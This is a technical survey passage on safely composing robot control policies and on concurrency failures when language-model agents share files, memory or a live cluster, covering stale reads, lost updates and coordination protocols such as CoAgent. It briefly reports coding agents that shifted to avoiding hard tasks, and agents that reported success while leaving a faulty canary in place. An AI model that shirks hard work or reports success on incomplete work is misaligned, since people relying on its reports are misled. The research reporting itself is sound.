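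Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, do include the limits. Their algorithm runs once, before the robot is switched on:

1. Cover the safe states with small cubes.
2. At the centre of each cube, find the command that satisfies the conditions with the largest margin.
3. If the best margin is negative, report that the functions are incompatible.
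4. Otherwise, use a bound on how fast the conditions change from state to state to work out how far around the centre the same command still works.
5. If that region doesn't fill the cube, divide the rest into smaller cubes and repeat.

For the corridor state, the best command is 0.15, with a margin of −0.35. If the algorithm stops, its answer is exact, and it always stops if some positive margin is available everywhere. But it can require a very large number of cubes. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so ten cubes along each variable gives 10¹⁴ cubes.

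In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) aim to avoid the joint check by designing each function separately so that together they always leave a permitted command. They demonstrate the method in simulation on an orientation control system. This approach suits a library of skills better, since pairwise checks aren't enough. With two motors, for example, the conditions u₁ ≥ 0.2, u₂ ≥ 0.2 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.2 are compatible two at a time, but no command satisfies all three.

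### Walking while the arms move

A humanoid's legs and arms have separate motors, so walking and reaching are coherent options in Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan's sense. They still interfere, because a moving arm shifts the robot's centre of mass and pushes back on its torso. If developers train a walking policy with the arms held still, its training doesn't include these disturbances, so its success rate is guaranteed only for walking alone.

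The legs disturb the arms as well. In *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025), the arm policy learns to place the hands relative to the torso, so the hands bob up and down when the robot walks. An additional policy corrects this by adjusting the arm policy's targets, and it kept the hand close to a height of 0.9 m during walking. It doesn't hold the hand still horizontally, because then the robot could hardly walk.

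Varying the arm positions during training can make walking more robust. *REFINE-DP* (2026) trained the leg policy with randomised arm configurations, and the arm policy with varied physical conditions to prepare it for loads, outside forces and leg movement. As a related precaution, *STRIDER* (2026) leaves the arms and waist out of its training score for natural walking, which compares the robot with a recorded human gait, so that arm movements don't distort the score.

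Another option is to train a leg policy and an arm policy together, as in *FALCON* (2025). Both policies receive sensor readings from the whole body, and the training simulation pushes on the hands with forces up to the limits of the arm motors. *ULC* (2025) instead uses a single policy for the legs, torso and arms.

A single policy does not eliminate interference. According to *PILOT* (2026), separate controllers may pursue conflicting objectives, but a single policy is harder to train because an update that improves one objective can worsen another. Using one therefore moves the interference from deployment to training, where developers have a chance to notice it.

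*BAT* (2026) compares the two designs on 5,171 motions in 12 groups. The single policy was more stable when running and jogging and followed leg movements better, while the separate policies generally followed arm movements better. *BAT* therefore switches between them while the robot is moving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating legs from arms, because the two controllers come from different projects, FALCON and TWIST, and differ in other ways.

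### Training disturbances as a tested rely condition

The range of disturbances used in training acts as a rely condition. For *REFINE-DP*'s walking policy, the condition is roughly "the arms may be in any of these configurations". For *FALCON*'s policies, it includes "the hands may meet any force up to the arm motors' limits". Developers rarely write such conditions down, but *SEEC* (2025) states two assumptions that its arm controller depends on: the arms are so light that they barely push back on the base, and the walking controller keeps its balance whatever the arms do. The first may well fail when the robot picks up something heavy.

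Training or testing over a random range of arm positions can miss the worst case, as can any random test of a rely condition. Suppose a simulator picks a new arm position at random for each stride, and half the positions add to the robot's sideways sway. The chance of drawing ten such positions in a row is 1 in 1,024, but an arm that swings in time with the steps produces them every time, so a walking policy might pass many random tests and still fall when the robot waves.

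A measured fall rate also stops applying if developers install a new arm policy that moves faster than the one tested. They could at least cap the arms' speed and reach in software to keep new policies within the tested range.

Joint training has a narrower rely condition still, because each policy has mostly met the other one.

### Blending two policies

Instead of choosing between two skills, a robot can mix their commands. Esteban, Rozo and Caldwell (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Concurrent Discovery of Compound and Composable Policies*, study policies that give each joint a normal distribution of commands, and they combine these in two ways. With weights wₖ, means mₖ and standard deviations σₖ, the weighted sum has the mean

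m = Σₖ wₖ mₖ

and the weighted product has the mean

m = (Σₖ wₖ mₖ/σₖ²) / (Σₖ wₖ/σₖ²)

If one policy outputs 0.5 and the other −0.2, each with a weight of ½, the sum gives 0.15 regardless of their standard deviations. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second 0.3, the product gives 0.43, because it gives more weight to the policy with the narrower spread. This helps when a joint matters to only one of the skills. If it matters to both, the result may suit neither, like the average of the two safety filters.

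The weights can differ between joints and change with the state, so a blend can let one skill control the head while another controls the wheels. Esteban and colleagues train the weights and the separate policies together on the same experience, so each policy learns from situations that the combined behaviour creates.

Blending policies is closely related to adding action values. An action value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward a robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many learned policies choose actions with probability proportional to e^Q. For these policies, adding two skills' values amounts to multiplying the policies, because e^(Q₁ + Q₂) = e^(Q₁) · e^(Q₂).

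The sum can be badly wrong when the skills can't both succeed. Suppose skill A earns 1 for reaching the left room at the end of a corridor, skill B earns 1 for reaching the right room, and each earns 0.7 for reaching a nearby hall. The robot has time to reach only one of these places.

| First move | A's value | B's value | Sum | Reward the robot can really get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
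| Hall | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The blended policy takes the corridor and collects a reward of 1. A policy trained on the combined reward would go to the hall and collect 1.4. A's and B's values are both correct, but each is calculated as if its own skill will make all the later decisions.

Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, call the error in the estimated values the *composition loss*. They compared several blends with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trained directly on the task. The blends ended up performing worse than the directly trained policy on two simulated robots, with five training runs each. But they performed better on tasks that neither had trained for, which is the purpose of reusing skills. Liu and Ahmad conclude that the blends have "no performance guarantee" on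 either kind of task.

*Generalized policy improvement* has a proven lower bound on performance. It evaluates each existing policy on the combined reward and picks the action with the highest value under any of them. If the values are exact, the resulting policy performs at least as well on that reward as each existing policy. It may still perform far worse than a policy trained for the joint task, and the values a robot learns are only estimates.

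### Training each part against the worst permitted neighbour

*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) builds the rely condition into training. Each component of a system has a specification, such as "never more than 20 cars waiting at this traffic light for the next 100 steps". The learner controls one component and plays a game against an opponent that controls its neighbours. The opponent may do anything the neighbours' specifications allow, so the learner prepares for the worst permitted behaviour instead of typical behaviour.

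During operation, a component observes its neighbours' states only as coarse labels. For the traffic lights, the label shows whether a neighbour has fewer than 10 cars waiting, 10 to 20, or more than 20. The component must also have at least one policy that can satisfy its own specification.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that if the two games give probabilities v₁ and v₂, both specifications hold together with probability at least v₁ × v₂. For 0.95 and 0.90 that is 0.855, slightly more than the 0.85 obtained by subtracting both failure probabilities from 1. These probabilities can be multiplied, unlike ordinary test results, because each already allows for the worst behaviour of the neighbouring component, and because each component's next state is drawn independently given the current states and actions.

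The assumptions must be true at the start. If every junction starts jammed, each controller's assumption about its neighbours is false, so all the conditional guarantees hold even though no traffic moves. Starting every component in a safe state avoids this, by the same step-by-step induction that justifies the parallel rule.

Kazemi and colleagues tried the method on three simulated problems:

- Two agents on a 4 × 3 grid learned to swap places without colliding, after 10 minutes of training on a laptop.
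- Sixteen rooms in a ring had to stay between 17 and 23 °C. Because the rooms are alike, training one with its two neighbours was enough, and this also took 10 minutes.
- Nine junctions had to keep their queues short, and training took 100 minutes.

They estimated the success of the learned policies in the last two by running 1,000 simulations. The theorem concerns the exact values of the games, but a neural network learns approximations, so the bound doesn't necessarily hold for the trained controllers.

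The approach would suit a humanoid's legs and arms, which have separate commands and affect each other through their states. It would need changes to handle the gaze and navigation skills, since both command the same head. Each component in the model reacts to its neighbours' states, so the leg policy could train against the push from an arm motor only if the arm's state included that push.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies similar contracts to teams of different robots. Each contract gives a subtask, a time limit and a required success probability, and robots that meet the same contract can replace one another. The teams completed every final evaluation run in three simulated environments, with five training runs in each. The competing methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

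Klukas and Neary's method runs only one subtask at a time, which made some runs longer than those of competing methods. They assume that idle robots don't interfere, and they leave concurrent subtasks to future work. In their main example, robots that move like chess pieces open gates in a maze, and idle pieces never get in the way because several can stand on the same square. On a shared body, however, an idle arm can interfere because the legs have to carry its weight.

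## Failures observed when language-model agents share state

A robot's controllers disturb each other many times a second, but each can often correct for this at its next step. A language-model agent may act on information it read minutes earlier. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for multi-agent systems, a model call takes seconds to minutes, and other agents can change the same files or records several times during one call.

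An agent may not notice when shared state changes, because what it read earlier stays in its conversation history and the model tends to treat it as current unless something prompts it to read the state again. Finding the mistake later may not help if the agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a constructed example. One agent reads in a shared record that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, even though every component has worked as designed.

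### Khan's four anomalies

In Khan's model, agents share a memory made up of named cells and a registry of available tools. Each operation has three phases:

1. Read: the agent records the values of some cells and the list of tools.
2. Generate: the model works out what to write and which tool to call. This phase has no time limit, and other agents may act during it.
3. Write: all the operation's changes to the shared memory take effect in one atomic step.

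Effects outside the shared memory, such as emails and payments, happen one at a time, and cancelling the operation doesn't withdraw them.

*Stale generation* occurs when agent B changes a cell c after agent A has read it and before A writes. If r_A is the time of A's read, and w_A and w_B are the times of the two writes, the definition requires

r_A < w_B < w_A, and the value A read from c differs from the value B wrote there.

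The flight booking and the overdraft of the shared budget are both examples. The definition applies whether or not A used c, and even if a third agent restores the old value before A writes, so some cases that meet it are harmless.

A *phantom tool* is a tool that was in the registry when an agent chose it but has been removed by the time the agent writes. For example, an administrator may withdraw a refund tool while the model is still drafting the refund.

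In a *causal cascade*, one operation uses the output of another that is later cancelled, but the dependent operation is not undone. Khan tested this with a planner that wrote a plan for a support ticket, an executor that acted on the plan, and a supervisor that could retract it. Over 200 sessions with each of three models, the supervisors retracted 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of the plans, 120 in all. Without a safeguard, the executor's result remained in place every time a plan was retracted.

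*Tool-effect reordering* needs only one agent. An operation issues two or more effects in one order, and they take effect in another.

### Measured rates and the assumption of determinism

Khan looked for stale generation in three small workloads of 100 sessions each. They ran on AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Workload | How the agents shared data | Sessions with stale generation |
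|---|---|---|
| Edit-review | an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes | 100% |
| Triage | a reporter, a triager and an engineer work in a pipeline with overlapping reads | 35% |
| Plan-execute | the executor reads the plan after the planner has written it | 1% |

The two extreme rates resulted from the workloads' designs, since edit-review made the anomaly hard to avoid and plan-execute left almost no opportunity for it. The triage rate depended on the order in which the model called its tools, but it describes a single pipeline that Khan built for the test. None of the three rates estimates how often the anomaly occurs in deployed systems.

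A stale read may also make no difference to what the agent does. Khan tested this by rerunning agents with the same context, replacing only the stale value with the fresh one. The reviewer's output changed in all 43 cases, since it had originally reviewed an empty document. The engineer's decision changed in only 18 of 33 cases, because the ticket alone often determined the decision. The editor's output didn't change in any of 100 cases, because the definition it was writing didn't depend on what it had read. In edit-review, then, the stale value changed the output in only 43 of 143 stale generations, about 30%.

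Khan's model assumes that generation is *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Durable-execution engines, which restart a crashed workflow by replaying its recorded steps, enforce something similar, but ordinary model calls involve random sampling. Khan's proofs still hold for these calls because they concern recorded histories and establish only that a value changed between a read and a write, however the agent chose its output. Randomness undermines the further inference that the agent would have acted differently had it read the new value.

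Rerunning the prompt doesn't fully solve this problem, because a random agent may change its answer even when its input stays the same. Khan's version of the definition for random agents assumes that an agent always makes the same decision on identical values, which is true only of a deterministic agent. If the engineer's decision changed in a fifth of reruns on the same input, some of those 18 changes would be noise. A fair test would also measure how often the decision changes when the value stays the same.

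### Failures in released software

LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of steps. Its standard component for running tools, ToolNode, starts all the tool calls from one model turn at the same time. Khan asked models to use five tools to create a database, run migrations, load reference data, build a search index and finally switch on live traffic.

GPT-4o-mini put several calls into one turn in all 30 runs, and their effects happened out of order in 22. It issued all five calls together in 18 runs, all of which went wrong. The fastest call finished first, so the test system sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. Llama 3.2 grouped calls in only 3 of 30 runs, with two reorderings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call at a time.

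Khan used the real ToolNode component and real model choices but simulated the tools and their delays, so the figure of 22 in 30 depends on the delays chosen. With equal delays, no reordering occurred. The defect is hard to notice because ToolNode returns the results in the order the model requested, so a developer who reads the transcript sees the correct sequence. When Khan ran the calls one after another, all 33 groups took effect in order.

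Khan also reproduced a bug from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance. A to-do list was visible while the agent worked but disappeared when the run ended. A later step had returned an empty value for the list, which replaced the items because LangGraph by default keeps the last value written. Both test items remained when Khan used the project's own *reducer*, a rule for combining old and new values, and disappeared without it. The reducer then conflicted with another component that had declared the same field with an incompatible type, and removing the reducer brought the bug back.

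This is a lost update, but it is weak evidence about concurrency. The step that erased the list ran after the step that wrote it, so running the steps strictly in sequence would not have prevented the loss. The cause was a step with a larger footprint than intended, which wrote to a list it should not have changed. Khan doesn't claim that the bug meets the definition of stale generation.

Khan tested concurrent writes on Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents at once to read a shared plan and append a next step. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared. The six that survived amount to one per round, as one would expect if the last writer overwrote the others' text. Letta's documentation warns of such losses and advises giving each agent its own section, a form of ownership.

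### Teams of coding agents

Developers have also described collisions in their own large projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler at Anthropic. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, and the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000.

Each agent worked in its own clone of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second agent to pick another one. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

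Locking tasks by name worked as long as there were many separate tests to fix. Compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. A lock on a task's name doesn't help when all the agents need to change the same code. Carlini split the work by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel while the new compiler built the remaining files, which were chosen at random. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in those files, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

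Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes the company's first design, in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid hard tasks and make small, safe changes instead. Cursor finally separated the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

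*Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up by Lin, adds that each worker has its own copy of the code and reports only to the planner that requested the task. Cursor first had an agent check and merge all work, but removed this step because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and interfere with one another's work. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady without the rule, but gives no figure, and recommends a final repair pass before any release.

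Carlini did the opposite and tightened the automatic checks because new features had begun to break existing ones. The difference may come from scale, since a strict check that slightly delays 16 agents can stop several hundred.

A developer in the LangChain forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* reports that when five Claude Code agents worked on one repository at the same time, about 24% of the intended changes disappeared while the build still passed. The developer is building a product to prevent such losses and describes the test only briefly.

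### Separate working copies and merging

Separate working copies postpone a clash between agents until someone merges the copies. Git then compares both copies with the version they started from. If only one copy changed a passage, Git takes that change, and if both changed it differently, Git reports a conflict. Git compares only the text, not what the code does.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps copies of prices already looked up, and makes the existing update function clear the old copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without conflict. But if a customer looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the customer looks again, the service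 still returns 100. The cache relies on every price change clearing the old copy, and the second agent worked from a version of the code without that rule.

Some semantic conflicts make the merged program fail to build, such as when one agent renames a function that another agent still calls by its old name. The cache error doesn't cause a build failure, so only a test that combines the two features would catch it.

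Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured how often two agents satisfy two separate requests in one codebase. In their *contradictory* tasks, the requests call for conflicting changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. In their *complementary* tasks, the two parts must fit a shared interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

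| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| In parallel, exchanging messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |

In the parallel runs, both agents' changes passed their own tests in 58% of the contradictory failures. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of these, which would have alerted someone to the problem. Among the complementary failures, 53% merged cleanly and then failed because the two changes used inconsistent names, function arguments or data shapes.

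In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25%, about half the rate of a single agent doing both agents' work. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. One explanation is that agents can agree on who edits which lines and still misunderstand what each other's code will do.

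When agents worked in sequence on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwrites from 15% to 30% of hand-offs across the tasks. Transcripts suggest that agents often mistook another agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them.

Agents also can't make separate copies of everything they share. Lyu and colleagues point out that the live systems their agents act on can't be forked, so every write takes effect immediately, and their cluster case needs remedies other than a merge.

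### How common interference is

Cemri and colleagues audited multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, under headings such as poor specifications, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Khan says such lists rarely include concurrency failures, and suggests that current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared state.

To test this, Khan ran the stale-generation detector on the traces behind that audit. Khan's software could convert 600 of the 1,242 traces, and the detector found no cases in those 600. Stale generation requires one agent to read shared data that another agent then changes, which happened in few of these traces because most of the systems work through conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that share files, and it doesn't cover the 642 traces that the software couldn't convert.

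*Position* instead attributes many failures that auditors call poor coordination to concurrency. If one agent renames a function while another is writing a call to it, an auditor could record the broken program as misalignment, since neither agent told the other what it was doing, or as a stale read.

The results for coding agents partly support both readings. Opus 4.8 did far better on contradictory tasks when the second agent could see the first one's finished work, so much of the problem was missing information. But the agents could have shared that information through a message channel, which they used badly. An auditor could separate the two readings by running the same agents several times in parallel and several times in sequence. Failures that mostly disappear in sequence depend on timing, even if other faults contributed.

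How often interference occurs in deployed systems remains unknown. Benchmarks can't measure this rate because their designers choose tasks that clash. Xia and colleagues found that results varied greatly with the choice of tasks. They had GPT-5.5 write code that used 12 real functions from the web framework Django while a scripted change altered those functions, and the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When they gave agents 417 pairs of tasks from Django's history, they found interference in only one of 834 runs. Their earlier grading had reported many more cases because it ran extra tests on the merged code that it hadn't run on each change alone.

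The low figure is also biased, because its tasks came from changes that people had already reviewed and made compatible. Xia and colleagues had also excluded pairs whose original changes had textual conflicts.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, submitted by coding agents. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. Xu and colleagues merged one such pair from each of 716 repositories and found textual conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. They call these rates a lower bound on the harm from uncoordinated work, since the data cover only textual conflicts and a clean merge can still fail. But pull requests that are open together may come from agents that worked weeks apart, and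 some may be competing attempts at the same task, of which the maintainers want only one.

Error reports are just as incomplete, because a silent overwrite produces no error to report. LangGraph stops with an error when two parallel steps write the same field and no reducer defines how to combine the values. Khan found that error in issues or pull requests from 34 outside repositories.

Xia and colleagues conclude that measuring the real rate would require records of parallel agents' work before anyone reviews or repairs it, including the starting version, each agent's changes and the intermediate states.

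## Making concurrent agents equivalent to agents run one at a time

Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when many programs began to change the same records at once. They called a concurrent run *serializable* if its result could also have come from running the programs one after another in some order. Any error in the result of a serializable run isn't due to the overlap, so they didn't have to list every harmful case.

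### A test for serializability

Lyu and colleagues, who built the CoAgent system for coordinating agents, state the definition in two parts. Some order of the agents must exist such that

- every read by an agent returned what it would have returned in that order;
- every object ends up as that order would have left it.

The first part matters even when the final state is right, because an agent may already have told its user something false.

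Nobody has to try all the orders, of which ten agents have 3,628,800. Instead, draw a point for each agent and an arrow from agent T to agent U whenever

- T wrote a value that U then read,
- T wrote an object that U then overwrote, or
- T read an object that U then changed.

An arrow from T to U means that T must come before U. If the arrows form no cycle, we can order the agents so that every arrow points forwards. We can swap neighbouring steps that no arrow connects without changing the result, so repeated swaps turn the concurrent run into a sequential run in that order.

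In the shared-budget overdraft, B checked the balance before A's spend changed it, so B has to come before A. A also spent before B did, so A has to come before B. These two requirements form a cycle, so the test rejects the overdraft.

The test can also reject harmless runs. Suppose agents A and B each overwrite a timeout and a retry limit without reading either. A sets the timeout before B does, but B sets the retry limit before A does, so the arrows form a cycle. If a third agent then overwrites both settings, the result is the same as running the three in sequence.

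### What carries over from the stand-alone guarantees

Suppose every agent succeeds when it runs alone from a state that meets its precondition, and every serial order gives each agent such a state when its turn comes. Then every agent succeeds in any serializable run, and developers don't need to write rely conditions or inspect the steps of other agents. If each agent preserves an invariant such as "the balance is not negative" when it runs alone, the invariant still holds at the end of any serializable run.

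Lyu and colleagues make whoever sets the tasks responsible for meeting the condition about starting states, and they count a violation as a faulty specification, not a concurrency failure. The purchasing skills violate the condition when the budget is 100, because whichever runs second starts with 40. The Mars rover's two plans violate it in either order.

A later agent may also overwrite an earlier agent's result. If one agent sets a timeout to 60 and the next sets it to 30, both succeed, but only the second setting remains. A user who needs both results at the end still needs postconditions that are stable under the other agents' changes.

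### Two-phase locking

Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, showed that a program must not request a new lock after it has released one. The usual protocol, *two-phase locking*, works as follows:

1. Before reading an object, an agent takes a shared lock on it. Several agents can hold shared locks on one object.
2. Before writing an object, the agent takes an exclusive lock, which it can get only when nobody else holds any lock on that object.
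3. The agent keeps all its locks until it finishes.

This works because the arrows follow the order in which agents come to hold all their locks. If an arrow runs from T to U, U could get its lock only after T had released one, so T held all its locks before U did. A cycle of arrows is therefore impossible, because it would put an agent before itself in that order.

Locking stops the overdraft, but it can cause a deadlock. A and B both take shared locks to check the balance. Each then needs an exclusive lock to spend, and waits for the other to release its shared lock. A deadlock detector has to choose one of them, say B, undo its work and restart it. A then spends 60, and B finds only 40 left and stops. The skills could avoid the deadlock by taking an exclusive lock before checking the balance, if they know from the start that they may spend.

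Eswaran and colleagues also argued that a program needs to lock a logical part of the database, which a condition can describe, and not just particular records. A program that has examined every order above 100 depends on nobody adding another such order, but locking the existing orders doesn't prevent that.

### Optimistic validation

Kung and Robinson proposed in 1981 that programs should run without locks and check for conflicts at the end. *Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* divides a program's run into phases:

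1. Read: the program reads whatever it likes and keeps its changes in private copies.
2. Validate: the system checks whether other programs have changed anything it read.
3. Write: if nothing has changed, the system publishes all the changes. Otherwise it discards them, and the program starts again.

Everything a successful program read is still current when it commits, so the result is the same as if the whole program had run at that moment. The serial order is the order of the commits. In the budget example, A and B both read 100, A commits first, and B fails validation. B then starts again, reads 40 and stops.

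A program that changes nothing still needs checking if it returns a result. Kung and Robinson treat returning a result as equivalent to a write, because someone may act on the result.

Retries can change a success rate even when every run is serializable. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a quick patch that works 80% of the time or a slow, careful one that always works. Alone, it succeeds in 90% of runs. If other agents commit so often that the slow patches always fail validation, only quick patches commit, and the rate falls to 80%.

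Lyu and colleagues give two reasons why both methods suit agents badly. Database transactions usually take milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold locks for minutes or lose minutes of work. Both methods also require a system that can keep changes private until the agent finishes or undo them, but a running cluster applies each change immediately.

### The canary that no serial order produces

Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs services from packaged images. A faulty update had put the wrong image on several services, and a repair agent had to find and fix all of them. A release agent had to prepare a *canary* for a service called geo, using the same image as geo. A canary is a second copy of a service that later takes a small share of live traffic to test a release.

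| Step | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the wrong image, including geo | Its list doesn't include the canary, which doesn't exist yet |
| 2 | The release agent reads geo's image | It reads the wrong image |
| 3 | The release agent creates the canary | The canary has the wrong image |
| 4 | The repair agent restores the three services | geo is right, and the canary is still wrong |

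Both agents reported success, but the canary ended up with the wrong image. Running them one at a time, in either order, would have prevented this. If the repair agent had run first, the release agent would have copied the right image. If the release agent had run first, the repair agent would have found four faulty services and fixed them all.

The agents conflicted only through what they read, since one changed existing services and the other created a new one. The repair agent listed the services before the release agent added one, and the release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so the arrows form a cycle. The canary had no running copies yet, so the mistake would have triggered no alarm until somebody sent traffic to the canary.

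The repair agent's final check showed the new canary, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. Lyu and colleagues don't fault either agent's reasoning, because each step was correct when the agent took it.

### CoAgent's protocol

CoAgent relies on the agents' ability to repair their own work. A database can't tell whether a changed value matters to a program, so it has to block or restart the program. A language model can often tell, and can redo only the steps that depended on the old value. CoAgent works as follows:

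1. Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each a rank. The final result has to match running them in rank order.
2. CoAgent *filters* reads. An agent sees changes by lower-ranked agents and its own, but not those by higher-ranked agents.
3. Writes take effect immediately. Every tool that changes something also registers an *inverse*, which restores the earlier state.
4. If a write arrives after a higher-ranked agent has already changed the same object, CoAgent uses the inverses to put the changes in rank order.
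5. If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends the higher-ranked agent a notice before its next model call. That agent decides whether its plan still holds and repairs whatever doesn't.

In the budget example, suppose A ranks ahead of B, both skills read a balance of 100, and B spends first. When A's purchase arrives, CoAgent reverses B's purchase, carries out A's and notifies B. B now sees a balance of 40 and should abandon its purchase. Reversing B's purchase requires a seller who accepts returns.

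A late write needs no reordering if the higher-ranked agent replaced the old value without using it. For example, if A sets a timeout to 30 after higher-ranked B has set it to 60, the final value should still be 60, so CoAgent only records A's change. If B had instead subtracted 60 from a balance, A's late write would need reordering because B's result depends on the previous value.

CoAgent sends notices of changes only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because two-way notices can keep agents working forever. Suppose x and y both start at 16, and one agent must set x to y/2 while the other sets y to x/2. Both read 16 and write 8. If each learns of the other's change, both write 4, then 2, then 1, and neither ever finishes, which is called a livelock. Under CoAgent, if the agent responsible for x ranks first, it sets x to 8 and receives no notice about y. The other agent learns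 that x is now 8, sets y to 4 and stops. Running the agents one at a time in that order gives the same result.

### Three assumptions about agents

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final state matches the rank order once every agent has finished and dealt with its notices. The proof assumes that

- each agent succeeds when it runs alone from a state that meets its needs;
- each agent acts on shared state only through registered tools, stays within the reads and writes that those tools declare, and deals with a notice before doing anything else;
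- an agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether it matters and redoes exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

The last assumption makes the guarantee depend on a model's judgment, unlike the guarantees of locking and validation. The canary case shows how hard that judgment can be. If the release agent ranked first, the repair agent would receive a notice about the new canary and would have to recognise it as a fourth service to fix. In the run without coordination, the repair agent saw that same canary and dismissed it.

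The guarantee also covers only the state at the end of the run. The canary has the wrong image until the release agent repairs it, and a person or program outside CoAgent could act on that in the meantime.

An ordinary command line doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because CoAgent can't determine in advance what a command will read or change. Lyu and colleagues added a tool-building agent that can only read the target system. When a working agent needs a command, the tool-builder turns it into a tool with declared reads and writes and an inverse. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks and took 20% less time than an agent with a plain command line, which solved 45. The test had no competing agents, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools' hints about what to check.

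### Five protocols on ten conflicting pairs

To compare the protocols, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks. For each, they wrote a second task that would conflict with it. They ran every pair ten times under each protocol, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. A run counted as correct if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

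| Protocol | Speed compared with one at a time | Tokens compared with one at a time | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | about the same | undetected |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 aborts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | handled by notices |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. Runs with locking or validation were correct far more often, but were barely faster or even slower. The agents read widely at the start. Under locking, they therefore held many shared locks and deadlocked as soon as each needed to write something the other had read. Under validation, the wide reading meant almost any change by one agent forced the other to start again.

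CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of running the agents one at a time. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. The true rate of such errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The tests also had only two agents. If an agent misjudged each relevant notice with probability 0.05, independently of the others, a run with ten such notices would go wrong about 40% of the time.

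In a replay of the canary case, running one agent at a time took 50.2 seconds. Running both without coordination took 31.8 seconds but left the wrong image. The other protocols all ended with the right image.

- Locking took 53.1 seconds. The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the release agent had to wait and then redo all its work.
- Validation took 63.7 seconds. The release agent had read the whole section of the cluster, so each repair invalidated its work, and it lost about 32 seconds of work.
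- CoAgent took 32.8 seconds. The release agent learned that geo's image had changed and corrected one field of the canary, 6.4 seconds after the repair.

### Why Khan measured lower costs

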